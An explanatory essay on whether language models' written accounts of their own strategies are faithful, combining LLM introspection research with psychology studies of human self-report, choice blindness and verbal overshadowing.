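# Can a language model's written account of its own strategy be trusted?

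## What would make a model's account of its strategy true?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When asked how it solved a problem, what rule it follows or what it would do in some new case, a chatbot usually gives a clear and confident reply. A *written account* is any text a model produces about how it works on a task. The subject of the account is the model's *strategy*, meaning the factors it weighs and the steps it takes to get from a task to an answer. Doctors, lenders and safety auditors would like to rely on such accounts because the alternative, examining the model's internal workings, is slow and requires specialists. Whether they can depends on what happens inside the model while it writes.

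### How a model produces text

The model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer recomputes every vector. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*, and they carry its intermediate results.

Inside each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In the intuitive explanation in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), every token gets a query, which encodes the information to look for; a key, which encodes the information the token contains; and a value, which is the content passed on. Where a query matches an earlier key, the model adds the corresponding value to the vector at the query's position. That vector can therefore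 hold much more than the identity of the word there, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out. Nearly all current language models share this design, called the transformer.

At the top of the stack, the model turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. This randomness limits what can be explained. If two words had probabilities of 60% and 40% and the software drew the less likely one, there would be reasons for those probabilities but no reason why the draw picked that word.

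The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as the state that carries over from one token to the next. So when a model looks back at an answer, it can draw on results it computed while writing the answer, as well as on the words themselves. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put an out-of-place word into a reply by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked about it. The model disowned the word, but it accepted the word as intended when Lindsey had also planted a matching pattern in the activations from before that reply.

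What the layers compute depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples to make the outputs developers want more probable. The original text contains many examples of people explaining themselves, and Lindsey notes that models learn from these to sound as if they were looking inward, whether or not they are.

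Many models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as two successive draws. From a prompt $x$ the model produces reasoning $c$, and from both together it produces an answer $a$:

$$c \sim P(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim P(\cdot \mid x, c).$$

The prompt appears in both expressions. The answer can depend on the reasoning, but it can also come directly from the prompt, with little or no influence from the reasoning.

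### Four kinds of account

A model can describe its strategy before a task, during it, afterwards, or in a standing document, and it has different information available in each case.

A *forecast* is an account the model writes before it attempts the task. For example, it might write that it would refuse one request but not another, or that it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right. The forecast can be based on what the training text contained about language models, on tendencies that training left in the weights, or on a kind of rehearsal, in which the model computes what it would answer and reports some feature of the result.

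Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is the only kind of account that can be part of the strategy it describes, because the answer can depend on it. The reasoning can still be incomplete, since something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

When a model explains an answer afterwards, it produces new text by new computation over the earlier text and its stored activations. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, warn that other features of the input may influence this second computation, so that the answer and the explanation come from different processes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the stronger claim that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs, because an explanation comes from the same kind of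 prediction as the answer, with no extra information about how that prediction was made. This seems too strong, since the stored activations (keys and values) contain at least some of that information. But ordinary training gives a model no particular reason to use it when a stock explanation would read equally well. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, observe that one model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. Presumably the new model would also explain those replies as if they were its own.

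A *playbook*, or skill file, is a file of procedures and lessons that a model writes for its own later use. When the model opens the file in a new session, it normally has only the text, not the activations from the original work. Unlike an explanation, a playbook is meant to change what the model does next. Belinda Li argues in *Introspective Interpretability* that a model's self-descriptions should depend on its behavior and also affect it. If developers train a diagnostic model to write that it ignores users' suggestions, those suggestions should then influence its diagnoses less. Nothing guarantees this in current models, so a playbook may describe a strategy well without being useful as an instruction, or be useful without describing it well.

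### Three levels of description

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort loan applications, and the model declines an applicant with a modest income and large debts. An account of its strategy could list how much each input mattered: debts a great deal, income somewhat, and postcode not at all. It could instead list the steps: the model divides debts by income, compares the result with a limit, and declines the application if the result is over. Or it could describe the internal mechanism, the attention operations and patterns of activation that carried out the decision.

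An account can be right at one of these levels and wrong at another. Suppose the model writes that it divided debts by income, got 62%, and declined the application because the limit is 40%. A tester who varies the figures on many applications finds that debts and income do affect the decisions, about as strongly as the account implies. But the model may not do the division. It may instead match the application against patterns from thousands of similar ones, which gives the same decision nearly every time. The account is then right about the inputs and wrong about the steps. The opposite happens when a model does calculate the ratio and reports doing so, but leaves out the postcode, which determines the close decisions.

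Li distinguishes descriptions of behaviour, which concern a model's outputs and how they change with the input, from descriptions of mechanism, which concern its internal features, circuits and parameters. People mostly describe strategies as steps, which don't fit neatly into either category. A tester can only observe the model's behaviour or examine its mechanism, and has to infer the steps from one or the other.

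The choice of level can determine whether a sentence is true. Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which is false at any level. It also wrote that it had started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants. Comșa and Shanahan grant that, on a generous reading, this might correspond to activations that represent features of elephants, but they think it far more likely that the whole description came from imitating human writers.

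### Plausible, faithful, grounded

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness, which many researchers had conflated. An account is *plausible* if it convinces its readers, and *faithful* if it names the factors and steps that actually produced the answer. Human ratings measure only plausibility. Readers cannot judge faithfulness by reading the account, because anyone who already understood how the model got its answer would not need the explanation.

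An account can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but they wouldn't show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful an account is, and for which tasks and inputs.

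Faithfulness doesn't specify why an account is correct, so Lindsey also requires the account to be *grounded*, meaning that the process it describes must cause it, so that changing the process would change the account. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is correct, but its account isn't grounded, because it only learned the phrase in training and hasn't inspected itself.

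The same can happen with the declined loan. The model writes, "I declined because the applicant's debts are too high for their income." The sentence is plausible because refusal letters often give this reason. If debts and income did decide the case, it is also faithful, at least about the inputs. But suppose the model wrote it only because refusals in its training text tend to include it, and would have written it whatever had decided the case. Then the account is accurate by luck. When the model turns down another applicant because of a postcode, it will give the same explanation, which will be just as plausible but false. Such an explanation, sincere in tone but made up from what is plausible without access to the real cause, is a *confabulation*, and people produce them too.

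Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. The importance a model's account gives to debts might rise and fall with their real importance but always be too high.

To test whether an account is grounded, a tester has to change something inside the model, leave the text alone, and see whether the account changes to match. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this by altering activations. Changing the application is not enough. If the tester raises the debts, the decision and the explanation may both change simply because both depend on the application.

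Readers should check what each paper means by "faithful", because the word often stands for something weaker. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This property, called *simulatability*, is worth measuring, but the lucky account of the loan also has it, because an observer who learns that debts decide the outcome will predict the next few refusals correctly.

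Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests that look only at inputs and outputs measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs. A faithful account must be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one can be too, since the model may produce its answer and its explanation with entirely separate parts of the network. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the older practice of describing them as tests of faithfulness. If changing an input changes the model's answer, the tester has learned that the real process depends on that input. This reply works only for the first level of description, because an input-output test can support an account of which inputs matter but doesn't settle the steps or the mechanism.

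The tests are noisy even at the level of inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that deleting a comma can flip an answer, and that a model may still assign a sentiment to a text after the tester has removed every word that expressed one. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that every current measure is a proxy, because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning to check it against.

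### The dispute over "introspection"

Researchers often call a grounded self-report "introspection", but they disagree about what the word requires. Many philosophers think introspection involves *privileged access*, a way of knowing about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Comșa and Shanahan don't require this. On their "lightweight" definition, a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links what it describes to the report. They judge that the elephant poem case fails because it lacks such a link. They accept a second case, in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature setting was low or high. The setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the verdict, so a causal chain connects the setting to the report, even though part of it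 runs through text that anyone can read.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition of introspection is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, looks at the reading and correctly reports a fever. This would count as introspection under the lightweight definition, though hardly anyone would call it that. Song and colleagues therefore require the process behind a report to be more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Gemini's verdict fails this requirement, since another model could read the same sentence and guess. In their trials, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models.

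Suppose the bank's model rereads forty of its past decisions, finds that it turned down nearly everyone from one district, and writes that the postcode seems to count against applicants. If the report is accurate, it meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because a tendency in the model caused the decisions and the decisions led to the report. It doesn't meet Song and colleagues' definition, because an auditor could have reached the same conclusion from the same files with no more computation. Their definition would include a report on how much the postcode weighed in one particular decision, if an outsider could match it only by using more computation, such as by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from activations. Both definitions exclude the sentence about debts, which was right only by luck.

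Each definition has problems. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that the lightweight definition is only as good as its specification of which causal processes count, and Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, finds lightweight accounts too permissive to capture what is essential to introspection. Song and colleagues concede that, unless they exclude low-level states, a model with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would meet their definition, which is counterintuitive. Their definition also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. If the outsider can run the model, a model that predicts its answer by rehearsing it has no advantage, because the outsider can run the same rehearsal.

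Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, do count that rehearsal as privileged access, but conclude that privileged access is not enough. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything as its own state. They therefore also require the report to come from a representation of the model's state, not just from the state itself. Lindsey sets a similar condition, and also requires the causal path from the state to the report to stay inside the model, without passing through its written output. Lindsey admits that the experiments do not directly demonstrate a representation of the model's state.

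To someone deciding whether to believe a model's account of its strategy, the causal link matters more than whether the account counts as introspection. The bank learns something true and important from the report about postcodes, even though the model got it by reading its own files. Song and colleagues' stricter condition determines whether the bank gained anything by asking the model instead of giving the files to someone else.

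## How accurately do people describe their own strategies?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people who make a decision know more about how they made it than an outsider who sees the same information. Their results bear on language models because a model that imitated human explanations perfectly would also reproduce any errors in them.

### Reasons taken from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, began by noting that people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name cannot explain how they did it, except to say that it came to them. Yet the same people answer fluently when asked why they took a job or like a friend. Other psychologists had already suggested that people are aware of the results of their thinking and not of the thinking itself, but that did not explain the fluent answers.

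Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who give a reason for a response judge which of the things present could plausibly have caused it, and report that, rather than consulting a memory of the process. The theories behind these judgements come largely from the surrounding culture. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. On this view, a report is correct when the true cause is also the obvious one, but only by luck, as with the sentence about debts in the loan example.

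Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence came from a study presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the stockings, and they weren't sure why it occurred. They also admitted that some people may have denied the effect only to avoid looking foolish.

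An older experiment, which Norman Maier published in 1931, avoids that weakness. Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and people easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords. After each solution, Maier asked for a different one. The hardest was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people could not find it on their own. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving as he wandered around the room. They typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds of this.

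When Maier asked people how they had thought of the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." One, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even those answers may not show insight, because Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew to be a useless hint, before giving them the real hint of the moving cord. Everyone who saw both hints said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not. A twirling weight does look more like the source of a pendulum than a swaying cord does. Nisbett and Wilson note that this is a single spatial problem, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

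Nisbett and Wilson therefore also ran a verbal study, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to influence a later answer. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

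Some of these reasons may have been right. If 10% of students give the target answer without any cue, then about half of those who gave it after a cue would have given it anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that another factor may have mattered more than the one they manipulated. They also say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. The studies therefore show that such errors are possible and easy to produce, but they are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

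### Could an observer have guessed the same?

Nisbett and Wilson relied on an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows to work out where people's reports come from, since errors alone don't reveal this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied four details in the file: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and reported how much each of the five factors had influenced each judgement. The experimenters calculated a factor's actual influence by comparing the judgements of readers who had been given it with those of readers who had not.

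A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked that person. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
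| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For three of the four judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, but agreed closely with the guesses of observers who had read nothing. For intelligence, the readers' reports were very accurate, but so were the observers' guesses, which correlated 0.98 with the actual influences, presumably because everybody knows what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Song and colleagues' condition for introspection in language models is a stricter version of this idea.

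In 1978, critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have this access, rather than whether they have it.

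The table illustrates the statistical complaint. Each correlation compares only five factors, and each factor's value is an average over a group of readers. If the spilled coffee put some readers off and made others like the applicant more, its average influence would be close to zero, and a reader who correctly reported being put off would count as mistaken. The experiment shows that readers as a group shared the observers' theories, but it can't show whether any one reader knew what had influenced their own judgment.

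The comparison with observers is also hard to interpret, which *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes as one reason this line of research stalled in the 1980s. A participant and an observer can reach the same answer by different routes, so equal accuracy does not prove that the participant was guessing, nor does greater accuracy prove that the participant had access to the process. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to, what they intended and how they have reacted before. Someone who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his dislike of a new acquaintance who does this better than an observer can, without having observed the dislike form.

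### Explaining a choice one did not make

To get around this stalemate, the same group needed explanations they knew to be false, to compare with ordinary ones. They had found a way to produce these a year earlier. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, each photograph had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve. The participant then picked up a picture of the face they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

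Each of 120 participants judged fifteen pairs of faces, and the experimenter switched the faces in three of them. Participants noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 usable trials, or 13%. Including everyone who said in a later interview that something had been wrong raises the detection rate to at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to the rate. Participants did better with unlimited viewing time, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

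Some of the explanations were certainly confabulations, because they cited features that only the switched face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he picked her for her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the switched picture was not smiling. Most could have applied to either face. Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones.

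In a 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues looked harder for differences between people's explanations of real choices and their explanations after undetected switches. They collected 228 of the first kind and 163 of the second from 80 new participants, and counted hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns, word length and many other features. When participants talked for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same methods easily distinguished men's explanations from women's.

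These results show that a listener cannot tell a false account from a true one by its confidence or detail, at least for this kind of choice. They also show that people can fail to notice that their own account is false, since the participants were presumably as sincere about the switched faces as about the others. Johansson and colleagues (2005) mention a more radical reading, that people confabulate even about their real choices and that anyone who disagrees has to argue for it. The evidence doesn't require this reading, because invented and remembered explanations could sound alike simply because people describe faces in a limited number of ways.

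This finding has limited scope because participants had no stake in the outcome, and many had only two or five seconds to choose between strangers' faces. They were also holding a picture that seemed to show what they had chosen, so the experiment tests how people explain a misleading record as much as how they remember a decision. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that people may keep track of their actions more closely than their results. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action.

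### Asking what was in mind

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attributed inaccurate reports mostly to the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to in short-term memory, which holds the small amount of information in use at a given moment. The model therefore predicts which reports will be reliable from what would have been in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer, which may well be wrong. The shoppers, for example, had no reason to attend to position on the table.

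Ericsson and Simon distinguish verbal reports by how much work a person must do before speaking. In the most direct reports, people say thoughts that are already in words. Someone rotating a shape in the mind has to put it into words first, which takes extra effort but adds no new information. Reports are riskier when people have to pick out the type of thought the experimenter wants, or work out something they would not normally notice, such as their motives. "Why" questions usually fall in this last group. Ericsson and Simon also hold that talking changes people's thinking only when it forces them to attend to something they would otherwise have ignored.

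Accuracy also depends on when people report. A *concurrent* report, given while working, captures thoughts as they occur. A *retrospective* report depends on memory, and it gets less accurate when the experimenter waits until the end of a long session to ask, "How did you do these tasks?" By then the participant may have done dozens of tasks in slightly different ways, and has to construct a general answer from whatever comes to mind. Practice also makes strategies harder to report, because people stop going through intermediate steps that they could have described.

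Someone who adds 47 and 38 by first making 77 and then adding 8 has 77 in mind halfway through and can report it. An adult asked for 3 times 4 usually just remembers the answer. If an experimenter insists on hearing how they did it, they may describe a method they learned at school, because it is a plausible way to get 12. By Ericsson and Simon's reasoning, the first report deserves a good deal of trust and the second very little, even though both answers are right and both reports describe sound methods.

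Ericsson and Simon treat a report as behaviour to explain, like a reaction time or an eye movement, and do not want researchers to take even good reports on trust. A participant who says that she solved a problem by dividing it into subgoals could easily say this without remembering anything about her solution. If she immediately names the subgoals, and they fit the problem and the moves she made, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembered them. Specific details that a researcher can check against other evidence are therefore better evidence than a general description, however reasonable it sounds.

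This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson less than it first appears to. They acknowledged that people might describe a process more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them partway through or told them in advance to attend to it. They also accepted that people often know intermediate results. The psychology professor may really have pictured monkeys before he thought of the pendulum, but he could not report what had brought the monkeys to mind. Thinking aloud can reveal a sequence of thoughts, but it does not show what caused one thought to follow another or how much each consideration counted.

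*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, when they should test whether people know the process itself. It also argues that these sceptics mistake reasoning about a past decision, or recalling it, for introspection. On this view, a shopper who reports that she compared the pairs of stockings and thought the last one felt finest could be describing her decision correctly, even though she doesn't know why it felt finest.

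This defence of introspection has some force, but it is of little help to someone who wants to know what determined a decision, because the shopper's account leaves out the factor that distinguished four otherwise identical products.

### Are people right about what mattered to them?

The most favourable evidence comes from decisions in which people weigh several known features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option came with ratings on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts.

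Morris and colleagues then worked out the strategy from the choices themselves. In the textbook model, a person gives an option a value

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's rating on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the person places on that attribute, and then picks the option with the higher value. Shortcuts simplify this sum. A person might look only at the most important attribute, for example, and ignore the rest. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone followed the full formula, but it was the best description of only 40% of these participants. An experimenter who fits the wrong formula to someone's choices will get the wrong weights, and may then blame the person for misreporting them.

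Participants knew well how much weight they gave each attribute. The weights they reported correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Given descriptions of possible shortcuts, between 35% and 47% correctly identified which ones they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

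Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, but gave the observers more advantages. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had worked from a brief general description, whereas these observers saw all the choices of the person they were matched with and earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants did not. The observers still did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants. The participants were also more likely to identify the right method. These results count directly against Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people should be no better than observers at explaining their own decisions.

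It is unclear why the participants had an advantage. Someone may know from experience that she hates traffic, and report this without having observed its effect on any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues consider such knowledge unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers with a similar background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers. They acknowledge that neither result rules this explanation out, and suggest a further test: changing how people choose in a way they could not have predicted, such as with subtle visual cues, and seeing whether they can report the change. *Self-Interpretability* applies a version of the choice-weights test to language models, using preferences the models acquire in training.

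Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated how accurately people would report their weights. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and the senior faculty among them guessed even lower. The group's predictions about the shortcuts were almost exactly right.

A student thesis on food found much lower accuracy. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, barely above the roughly 11% expected from random guessing. But it is hard to identify the most important of nine attributes from 27 choices, especially when two are nearly equal, so some of the apparent errors may come from how the thesis measured people's choices. The thesis is a reason to doubt that the high figures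 for homes apply everywhere, but it isn't strong evidence that people know nothing about how they choose food.

### When human reports hold up

The experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, because they tested people under very different conditions. Morris and colleagues listed every relevant attribute in a table, labelled it in words, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that people had no reason to notice or suspect. People are most likely to be right about what influenced a decision when they paid attention to the factor at the time, when it could reasonably affect the decision, and when there are few other plausible candidates. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger.

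Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to overlook influences on their behavior such as the order in which they see things, comparisons with whatever came just before, and events that did not happen, such as not being greeted. They also expected people to overlook small causes of large effects. Insomniacs in one study blamed their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked hot bedrooms and cigarettes at bedtime. The longer the delay before people are asked, the more likely they are to forget what was present and give a standard explanation instead.

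To report their steps accurately, people must also have attended to them one at a time. Their reports therefore tend to be more accurate for slow, unfamiliar problems than for practised skills, and more accurate when given during the work than afterwards.

Training in explicit rules helps too, though it makes the reports harder to interpret. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how heavily they weigh different test scores or financial indicators. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were reciting what they had been taught. To check, they proposed asking the experts for the weights before they see any cases, or asking what weights a colleague would use. If those answers predict the experts' judgements as well as their reports about their own decisions do, the reports add no information.

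People's confidence is a poor substitute for any of these conditions. In studies by Morris and colleagues, participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their answers to questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict it.

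## Does putting a strategy into words make performance worse?

Asking people to explain how they do something can change how well they do it, and they may do it worse even if their explanation is accurate. The best-known example is memory for faces.

### Describing a face

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then wrote a description of the robber while others did an unrelated task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a photo line-up. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him, an effect called *verbal overshadowing*. Later studies usually found a smaller loss. They also reported more statistically significant results than expected from their small samples, which suggests that some failures to find the effect went unpublished.

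Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories that had registered their plans in advance. Participants watched the original 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and worked on a crossword for 20 minutes. They then looked at eight faces and chose one or answered "not present". Describing the robber lowered the rate of correct identifications by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). No laboratory's result was clearly different from zero on its own.

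The protocol, however, had two steps in the wrong order. In the main 1990 experiment, participants did the filler task first and described the robber just before the line-up. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 laboratories reran the experiment in the original order. The loss was then 16 points (12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found a loss. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had also tried having participants describe the robber before the filler task in 1990. They reported a loss of 22 points, but had so few participants that the true figure could have been anywhere from under 1 to 44.

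Timing therefore matters a great deal, but the replication can't show which delay is responsible. Schooler (2014) points out in *Turning the Lens* that reversing the order changed both the time from the robbery to the description and the time from the description to the line-up. If the second delay is responsible, describing a face may put people in an unhelpful frame of mind that soon wears off. Police would then have less to worry about, because witnesses rarely see a line-up straight after giving a description.

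Some of the loss may also be caution rather than worse memory. When participants in the replication failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were more likely than the others to answer "not present" instead of picking the wrong man. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews an experiment in which describing the robber improved accuracy when he was absent from the line-up, and made no difference when participants had to choose someone. But it also cites studies that found a loss even when participants had to choose. The replication can't settle the matter because its line-up always included the robber.

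### Giving reasons for a preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found a similar effect on preferences. They had 49 students taste and rate brands of strawberry jam, and asked some of them to analyse the reasons for their feelings. Those students' ratings agreed less with expert tasters' ratings than the other students' did. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons, or who rated every attribute of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

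Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. Giving reasons can lead people to base their choices on criteria that are poor guides to quality. Rating every attribute makes people's judgements more moderate, so the options seem more alike.

Disagreeing with an expert about jam is not obviously a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons doesn't prove harm, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. Their argument that reflection does harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences when they aren't asked for reasons. But the change matters even if it is harmless. If people take their reasons from shared theories, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, and then adopt the preference those reasons support, asking for an explanation has helped create the preference that the explanation was meant to describe.

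### Thinking aloud and explaining

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best tested Ericsson and Simon's prediction that explaining one's thoughts can alter them but simply voicing them does not. Their meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of almost zero (a correlation of −0.03), while instructions to describe or explain improved performance on average. Both kinds of talking tended to make people slower.

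So the change in performance comes from explaining, and its direction seems to depend on the task. Having to justify each move in a logic puzzle may lead someone to notice a better one, while having to explain a judgment about jam may lead them to think about texture because it is easy to discuss.

Thinking aloud may still impair performance on some tasks even if its average effect is zero. Chin and Schooler describe a 1993 study in which it impaired performance on insight problems, which need a sudden change of viewpoint, but not on problems people could solve by analysis. In a 2002 study, thinking aloud impaired reasoning in East Asian Americans but not in European Americans. Schooler admits that his team found the effect on insight problems harder to obtain in later work.

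The finding that thinking aloud does not make people perform worse probably does not apply to language models. People who think aloud mostly voice thoughts they would have had anyway. A model prompted to reason step by step writes text it would not otherwise have produced, then bases its answer partly on that text. The prompt is therefore more like asking a person to explain their thinking than asking them to think aloud.

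### Six tasks that people do worse by thinking

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where verbal thinking makes people perform worse. The table covers the three models tested on all six. Each cell gives the figure for answering directly, then the figure for reasoning first.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
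|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar (% correct) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Face recognition (% correct) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Labels with exceptions (passes needed; fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Logical inconsistency (% correct, largest set of sentences) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
| Tilting cups (% correct) | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
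| Choosing an apartment (% correct, closest choices) | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

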